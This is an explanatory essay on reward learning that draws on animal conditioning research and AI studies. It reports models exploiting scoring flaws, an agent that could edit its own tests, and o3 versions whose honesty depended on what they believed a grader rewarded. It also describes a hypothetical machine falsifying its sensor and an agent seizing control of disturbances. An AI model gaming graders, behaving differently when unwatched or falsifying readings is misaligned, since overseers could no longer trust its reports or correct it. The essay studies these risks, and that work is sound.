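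The best-supported approach is to limit the reward for steps and judge success or failure by checking the result. Gradually removing the step reward is promising for long tasks, but the main evidence is one set of runs on video editing. All these methods still depend on the final check, and an agent that can edit its own tests can pass them without doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites evaluations in which OpenAI's o3 and other models exploited weaknesses in how a task was scored instead of completing it.

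### Goblins

A reward for style can't be checked against a final answer, and a small side effect can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched and rose further with later models.

The cause was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

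OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit had generalised, as when a dog that has earned treats for sitting in the kitchen also sits in the garden. OpenAI reports no comparison model trained without the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the increase is circumstantial, though strong.

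The model's use of "goblin" is only analogous to conditioned reinforcement, because no one has shown that the word itself became a reward for the model. The scorer rewarded the word directly because it tended to go with playfulness, and the model then used it more widely.

Training on earlier models' answers probably made the habit stronger. Developers often train a model on examples of good answers, some of which earlier models wrote. If those examples mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them too, and its answers may later become training examples. Like Minsky's unit U, the system then learns from its own output. Imitation doesn't require a reward, so removing the original reward does not stop the loop. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, and found that other creatures the model often mentioned included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

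OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered them out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress the mentions, which hides the habit without undoing it. The company also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins freely.

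## Do learned rewards become goals in their own right?

OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the company removed the reward for it. A habit that outlasts its reward can look like a goal, but there are simpler explanations. A dog that sits to hear a click may do so because it expects food to follow. It may instead expect nothing in particular, and sit because past training gave the click a value that nothing has yet corrected. Or the click may have become part of the dog's reward function, so that the dog wants it for its own sake, as it wants food.

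### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that the dog will sit as long as clicks still lead to food. Their predictions differ when an experimenter devalues the food or keeps clicking without giving it.

| What the signal is to the animal | Food made unattractive before the test | Signal repeatedly given without food |
|---|---|---|
| A means to food | Does not work for the signal | Stops once it learns that no food follows |
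| Something with stored value | Works for the signal | Works less and less, then stops |
| A reward in its own right | Works for the signal | Keeps working for it |

In standard TD learning, a click that predicts food gains a stored value but does not become a reward itself. Suppose a click has a value of 1 for a TD learner, and the food then makes the learner ill in another room. The click keeps its value because it did not sound during the illness, so no TD error changed it. When a lever later produces the click, the learner gets a positive error and presses more. But each click without food lowers the click's value, so the pressing fades. If each click had become a reward of 1, pressing would keep its full value no matter how often the food failed to follow.

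### Making the food unattractive

Parkinson and colleagues ran the devaluation test in 2005. As Rigoli describes it, their rats first learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which causes sickness, so that the rats no longer wanted it. In the test, pressing a lever produced only the cue. The rats still learned to press it, so they valued the cue for more than the sugar water it had predicted.

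Such a test works only if the animal knows it no longer wants the food. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats that had eaten a food only when hungry kept pressing a lever for it when full, as often as hungry rats did. They stopped only after tasting the food on a full stomach.

Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, trained 11 rats with a cue that preceded flavoured sucrose pellets. They then devalued the pellets for some of the rats by pairing the food with injections that made the rats sick, until they refused to eat it. The other rats had the same injections on days when they had not eaten the pellets. In the test, one response, such as pulling a chain, produced one second of the food cue, and another produced a control cue. The rats responded more for the food cue, and devaluation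 made no detectable difference. Twelve more rats, the healthy comparison group in a study of brain damage, gave the same result.

Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, found something similar in 27 rats, with three seconds of darkness as the signal. Devaluation greatly reduced how many pellets the rats ate but did not significantly reduce their pressing for darkness (p = 0.11). A real but moderate reduction could easily produce that p-value. Together, the experiments are good evidence that some of a signal's power to reinforce survives devaluation, but they are too small to rule out a partial loss.

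It is less clear how long the surviving power lasts. In another part of the same work, 36 rats could press a lever for darkness, without any food, for half an hour on each of four days. Every day, they pressed it more than a lever that did nothing. This may not mean that darkness had become a reward in its own right, because food had followed only a third of the signals in most of the training, which slows extinction, and the rats also received varying doses of amphetamine during the tests. *The amygdala*, a 2013 review of the brain region most closely involved, calls conditioned reinforcement extremely persistent, whereas Rigoli cites older work in which signals gradually stopped motivating animals once the reward no longer came.

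### What the signal brings to mind

Burke and colleagues also found that a signal can work in a way that should be sensitive to devaluation. They gave five rats two equally attractive kinds of pellet, say banana and grape, and taught them that one light preceded banana pellets and another preceded grape pellets. They then added a different sound to each light and followed both combinations with banana pellets.

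The rats already expected banana after the banana light, so they learned nothing from the sound added to it. After the grape light they expected a different but equally good flavour, so they could learn that the sound added to that light meant banana. Blocking should have kept that sound from gaining any general value, because the food was no better than expected.

The rats worked about as much for the sound that signalled a particular flavour as for a normally trained cue, and they worked less for the sound from which they had learned nothing. In a companion experiment, rats stopped working entirely for such a flavour signal after the food was devalued. A signal can evidently reinforce behaviour either through a general value that survives devaluation of the food, or by bringing to mind a particular food that the animal still wants.

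The TD account gives the flavour sound almost no value, so it does not easily explain why rats worked for it. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Sharpe and colleagues, whose rats expected sucrose after a preconditioned sound but would not press a lever to hear it. Unlike the preconditioned sound, however, the flavour sound had itself come just before food. Incomplete blocking could also explain why the rats worked for the flavour sound, but it would not explain why devaluation stopped them.

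The time between a signal and a reward may affect what the signal brings to mind. *Training-Dependent Change in Content of Association in Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* (2021) describes rabbits that heard a tone before a shock near one eye. When the shock followed quickly, they learned to blink that eye and their heart rate changed. When it came later, only their heart rate changed, as though they had learned that the tone meant something bad but not where it would happen.

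Early signals in a chain may keep their value in the same way when the food loses its value. In work by Rescorla that Rigoli cites, one signal preceded food and another signal preceded the first. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals no longer reacted to the signal next to the food but still reacted to the more distant one. Rigoli concludes that the distant signal's value had become independent of the food. However, Rescorla measured only Pavlovian reactions, and nobody has tested whether an animal would work for the distant signal after devaluation.

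### The case for a changed reward function

When people or animals plan, they imagine where each action would lead and judge the outcomes by their reward function. Rigoli argues that a signal first gains a stored value through Pavlovian conditioning, and that this value then enters the reward function used in planning. He suggests that evolution favoured this because planning every step to the final reward is too difficult. For example, someone who treats money as good in itself does not have to work out each time what it will buy.

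One objection is that a reward function by definition contains no stored values. Rigoli replies that this definition would rule out any learning of the reward function, which is a fair answer to an objection about terms. The evidence is a bigger problem. In Parkinson's experiment, rats had to press the lever before they could learn that it produced the cue. A TD learner with an ordinary stored value for the cue would have learned to press too, so the result doesn't show that the cue had become part of the reward function.

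A better test would make the food unattractive, then let a rat discover a new route to the cue without taking it. A rat that planned towards the cue would use the route at its first opportunity, while one with only a stored value would have to try the route first. Extinction also fits a stored value better than a changed reward function. An extinguished signal might regain its power in a different place, as extinguished Pavlovian responses do, but Rigoli notes that this remains untested for conditioned reinforcers.

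Rigoli also proposes that people adopt goals they see others pursue, without any pairing with reward. He considers the best evidence for this to be a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, earning plastic discs for correct answers did not improve the children's performance. It did after they watched others receive discs.

The discs never led to anything else, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want them for their own sake. But a child who sees others receiving discs may reasonably assume they are good for something, or may want one in order to be like the others. The experimenters could have tested the first possibility by telling the children the discs were useless and seeing whether the children still worked to get them.

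### Agents that keep a caregiver's reward

Designers can deliberately build learned rewards into a machine's reward function. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) did this in a simulation of upbringing. An agent moved around a small grid and received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, but left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent then soon stopped going to the square.

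A second type of agent used the caregiver's rewards to train a network that predicted them. Once the caregiver had left, the agent received the network's predictions as its reward:

total reward = environment's reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent. After its caregiver left, this agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver stayed. It could also keep learning in harder grids, with five obstacles instead of one. In a two-player version, it learned to move a boulder out of the other player's way and kept doing so after the caregiver left.

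Here the reward function itself has changed. The network learned only from rewards the caregiver gave, so the reward it predicts does not fall when the caregiver's approval stops. The agent therefore keeps mistaken lessons as well as good ones. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often and began to travel in loops.

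The simulation is evidence that this mechanism would let values outlast a teacher, though it does not show that children learn this way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that if the caregiver had rewarded the agent for lifting the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal, when it was only a way to help the other player.

### When a reward model mistakes means for ends

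*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the confusion of means with ends mathematically. In its example, an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes them will serve more vegetables, even though she might have preferred a healthier ice cream.

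Let r be the person's true reward for each state and V the state's value. The agent's reward, r̂, mixes the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where β is above 0 and at most 1. A small β might seem harmless, since it only adds a little encouragement for useful steps.

Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show why treating a learned reward as a goal in its own right can be disastrous. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, where each attempt to leave has a small chance of succeeding. When an attempt succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, but the agent must then return to the common state.

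Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points of true reward, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent's reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 5. Under that function, a round trip earns 105 points, or about 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

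Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed β, however small, leads to this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. They also examined a widely used method of training reward models on people's choices. If people compare single steps partly by where each step is likely to lead, and the training data are sufficient, the method learns V instead of r. In this three-state world, the agent then gets stuck.

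The disastrous outcome has been proved only for the three-state world, but something similar has happened in a video game. On its way to a key, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward there indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

In these cases the reward model is wrong, and the agent correctly maximises the reward it receives. A TD learner with the true reward function would also give the stepping stone a high value, but it would move on, because the stone is valuable only as a way to reach the goal. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem for the same reason.

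### Goals that drift and goals that stay fixed

Herd, Read and colleagues (2018) argue in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that preventing learned rewards from becoming goals would replace one danger with another. They call a change in what an agent wants "motivation drift". People learn to pursue money because it predicts other good things, and some go on to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. If an AI system acquired goals by association, they could change just as unpredictably.

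One remedy is to fix the system's goals in advance and have it work out each time which action would best achieve them, though its concepts may change as it keeps learning about the world. Herd and colleagues call this representation drift. A system with the goal of producing as many diamonds as possible starts by defining them in terms of carbon atoms, and might misapply that definition once it learns about quarks. A system with the goal of making people happy might decide that forcing heroin on them would do this better.

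Herd and colleagues think motivation drift partly protects people from this second danger. A Christian who began helping the poor to follow God's word may still think it worthwhile after losing their faith, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. If a designer prevents learned values from becoming goals, the system loses this protection, and everything depends on how it interprets the original definition.

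Herd and colleagues describe a real conflict, but their argument does not show that the human approach is clearly safer. The process that preserves the former Christian's good habit could preserve a bad one. Their argument also relies, without evidence, on the claim that most people would arguably use great power benevolently. Their comparison with stamp collecting suggests that learned goals can move far from anything a designer intended.

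The risks of fixed goals are easier to demonstrate, since the racing boat circled in its lagoon even though its reward never changed. A TD learner is a partial compromise, because its reward stays fixed while the values it has learned for cues can fade if those cues stop leading to reward. But someone or something must still decide when to give the reward, and a trained reward model can also represent the goal incorrectly.

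Herd and colleagues also suggest that an agent could use stored values to choose what to think about, but choose its actions by fully predicting their consequences. This would save a lot of computation and keep stored values from directly determining the agent's actions. The agent would still need a definition of its goal that remained sound as its concepts changed.

### Does a language model follow its grader?

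A language model that has often earned reward by satisfying a grader might start to aim for the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this. The study calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is narrower than the runaway pursuit of a signal. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor after release.

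In one test, a model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. Such cases are suggestive, but a model may distrust claims in a prompt, or act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them in its reasoning. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training.

They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The measure is

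grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, authority prefers the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, authority prefers f)

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions and each rate is how often that copy's code uses it. If one copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the authority would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The comparison matters because a single copy might use more comprehensions simply because its documents mentioned them often, or because it inferred that users wanted them too.

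Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified reports. A model like this could behave honestly in a test because it expects the grader to reward honesty, but differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

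The researchers checked the measure on models with known training. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. This version's average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed much less, consistent with Redwood's judgement that this model had learned the habit less deeply. The researchers also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please.

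These checks support using the measure to compare versions of the same model. A single gap is harder to interpret, since the original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points without Redwood's training. A large gap also doesn't show that a model has found a flaw to exploit, as the models that padded their solutions for step rewards had, because a model can follow its grader's wishes by doing the task properly. A model can also exploit a flaw out of habit, without representing a grader.

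The study does not show whether the model values approval for itself or uses it as a means, for instance to avoid modification or gain influence later. A version of the devaluation test might help, in which researchers also train both copies to believe that the grader's scores no longer have consequences. If the gap disappeared, the model had probably been using approval as a means. If the gap remained, the model might value approval for itself, or it might have a habit of following graders that further training without that reward would weaken.

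## Can satiation keep reward-seeking within limits?

A hungry rat works hard for its first food pellets, less hard for later ones, and stops after a full meal, because each pellet is worth less to a rat that needs less food. Psychologists call this decline in value satiation. If every reward worked like this, a learner that mistook a means for an end would probably do less damage, because it would eventually have enough and stop seeking more.

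### Rewards that are hard to get enough of

A token that buys only grapes should lose its value once its owner has eaten enough grapes, but one that also buys water and a ride home keeps some value as long as its owner wants any of them. Skinner called tokens of the second kind generalised reinforcers, and money is the main human example. The choices of Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees suggest that a token's value still depends on need. But people can also save money for future needs, so there is no obvious point at which they have enough.

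In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, found a reward that seems not to depend on need. Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in a rat's brain as the rat explored an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then showed that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves, and published the result in 1954. In a later 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating and drinking, pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down sharply after four to eight hours.

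Even this reward has some connection with need. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that hunger often greatly increased self-stimulation at sites where the current also made rats eat. Rats also don't always choose a stronger current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that delivered the same stimulation, but one slightly raised the current and the other slightly lowered it. Over sessions of six and four hours, the rats switched levers often enough to keep the current within fairly narrow bounds. They may have been avoiding the unwanted movements that strong currents can cause.

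### What the starvation experiments showed

In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy reported that some hungry rats starved themselves by pressing for brain stimulation instead of food. One explanation was that the current made the rats feel full. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats that pressed readily for stimulation. The rats could drink only by pressing a lever during a daily half-hour session. For four of these sessions, on consecutive days, a second lever delivered stimulation. Eight rats almost entirely neglected the water. After a two-week break, the experimenters repeated the test with food, and the same eight rats neglected that too.

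Rossi and Stutz had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They later switched off the stimulation lever and replayed the rat's own pattern of stimulation while it pressed for water or food. The stimulation did not significantly reduce this pressing, as it should have if it made the rats feel full. The rats had evidently gone without food or water because they preferred the stimulation.

The other eight rats kept eating and drinking. They had pressed more slowly for stimulation from the start, and their electrodes were in different places, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward's strength from that of the electrode's location. The rats also had only half an hour a day to eat or drink, and stimulation was available during that same half hour. A rat that chose stimulation got an immediate reward and felt most of the hunger later. The experiment does not show that a rat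 with food available all day would starve.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in a way that makes satiation part of it. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point. The animal's drive, D, measures how far it is from the set point, and the reward from an event is the reduction in drive:

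r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point is 10, the current level is 6, and the drive is the square of the distance between them. The drive then starts at 16.

| Unit of food | Level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 11 | 1 | −1 |

The same arithmetic shows why money is slow to satiate. If a token buys only one unit of food, this animal can use four tokens. If the token can buy a unit of water instead, and the animal's water level is also 6, it can use eight tokens, worth 7, 7, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1. Each additional need that a token can meet raises the number of tokens the animal can use.

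An animal that overshoots to 11 and then returns to 10 loses 1 and gains 1, so it earns nothing by going back and forth. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, as with potential-based shaping rewards. But this also means an animal that starves down to 0 before eating its way up to 10 gets the same total of 16 as one that goes straight there.

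Discounting makes the detour worse. With γ at 0.9, going straight from 6 to 10 is worth about 14.7, while dropping to 5 first reduces this to about 11.0. Overshooting by one unit and returning now loses 0.1, because the loss comes before the gain. Keramati and Gutkin proved that whenever γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted total of drive as low as possible. Splitting the reward into two parts shows why:

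r = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in brackets is a potential-based reward, which adds the same total whatever the animal does. The rest is a penalty for every time step spent away from the set point, and it disappears when γ is 1. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards at all.

They also ran a simulation to test whether a learner with no prior knowledge would wander into dangerous states before it learned to avoid them. A hundred thousand agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down on each of 1,500 trials. Their average level settled at the set point, and none got more than 61 units from it. This is reassuring where mistakes are small and reversible, as they were here, but an agent that could reach a fatal state in a single step would have no chance to learn from smaller mistakes first.

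### When a signal outlasts the need

A set point limits the primary reward, but learned values can lag behind it. Suppose a hungry learner has learned to value a light at 7 because food follows it, and it stores a single value for the light regardless of hunger. When the learner reaches the set point of 10, it still works for the light. The food then brings a reward of −1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the light's value falls to 3. The learner works for the light again, gets a reward of −3, and the light's value falls to zero. By then the learner has overeaten by two units, and it will undervalue the light the next time it is hungry.

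Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by treating the body's internal level as part of the situation, so the light has a different value at each level. The learner then has to experience each level, as Balleine's rats had to. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to explain how the brain might adjust learned values to current need. Even a good adjustment might not be enough, because devaluation experiments suggest that a signal can keep some of its effect after the animal no longer wants the food.

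Learned responses can also push an animal past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to counteract it when the cue came. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal.

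### Mistaken measurements and competing needs

Another experiment gave thirsty birds a key to peck for water. One group received the water in the mouth and the other directly in the stomach. Only the first group learned to peck. Yet in tests that mixed the two routes, when the birds stopped depended only on the total amount of water. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating reward from satiation. The reward is the animal's estimate, based on taste, of how much a drink will reduce its need, while satiation comes only from the water's real effect.

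The estimate lets an animal learn without waiting for digestion, but it can be wrong. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but has no calories. If every sip tastes like one unit of food but adds nothing, an animal at level 6 stays at level 6 and gets a reward of 7 from each sip, even the hundredth, unless it learns to correct the estimate. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their proof requires the estimates to be right on average.

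A machine that can alter its own sensor could exploit the same weakness. By changing a reading from 6 to 10, it would collect all 16 points at once, even if the real level kept falling. With a set point, the machine has no reason to push the reading to a million, but it still has a reason to falsify it.

A limited target also does not limit the effort an agent puts into reaching it. If random disturbances keep moving the level one unit away from the set point, the agent can gain by preventing them, perhaps by hoarding supplies or taking control of whatever causes the disturbances. Designers can reduce this incentive by not penalizing deviations within a band around the set point.

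To combine several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 2 and m is 1, as in the example above, the needs do not affect one another, and reducing the largest shortage gives the largest reward. If n is 4 and m is 2, a severe need reduces the value of meeting the others. A drink that cuts a water shortage from 2 units to 1 gives a reward of 3 to an animal with no other need, but only about 0.46 to one that is also 4 units short of food. This fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But in a machine, a broken sensor that always indicated a severe shortage could make every other need seem hardly worth meeting.

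### Language models with limits to respect

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, respect limits in simple text-only tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step it received the current levels, a separate reward for each objective and the full history, and had to reply with just one or two numbers.

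| Task | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One need | Keep a randomly changing level near its target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one level far too high |
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without running down the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Two goods | Divide up to ten units per step between goods with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one good |

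In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and then 35 units for the second need, starting at step 31. Its consumption kept rising, with a few interruptions, and reached 325 units at step 99, when the level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. The task gave one point for each unit consumed, which is a reason to go slightly above the target but not this far. On that step, the model earned 325 points for consuming and lost more than 100,000 for the excess.

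Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with the two goods. In one run, it put all ten units into the first good at every step from the 11th on. An even split would have earned about a third more from harvesting and avoided over 21,000 points in penalties for imbalance.

It is unclear how often this happened, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide failures that begin at different steps and affect different objectives. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Their annotated files include only runs with failures, and one of GPT-4o mini's examples with two needs is numbered ninth. This suggests that at least nine of its ten runs went wrong in some way, though the listed faults range from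 needless repetition to runaway consumption.

The models often did well for dozens of steps before going wrong, and Pihlakas and colleagues say that they rarely recovered afterwards. Their explanations include that training has given the models a tendency to maximise a single quantity, and that the models copy the pattern of their own earlier answers. Copying is the simpler explanation, and a series such as 15, 20, 25, 30 looks very much like it. In the resource task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3, 4, a cycle that doesn't maximise any quantity.

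Copying does not explain everything, since the models had the same kind of history in the one-need task and did well. Keeping track of two needs probably made the task harder, especially as the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In the task with two goods, telling the models that balance was beneficial helped considerably, but some runs still failed. Removing the history would be a useful test, and the models do not need it because each prompt gives the current levels. If they still pursued one objective without limit, copying could not be the cause.

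The study's February 2026 revision still covers only these two models, so it provides little evidence about newer ones. It also does not test training on set-point rewards, because the rewards were only numbers in the prompt and did not change the models' weights. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on rewards with set points or diminishing returns would make balance the best strategy, but they have not tried it.
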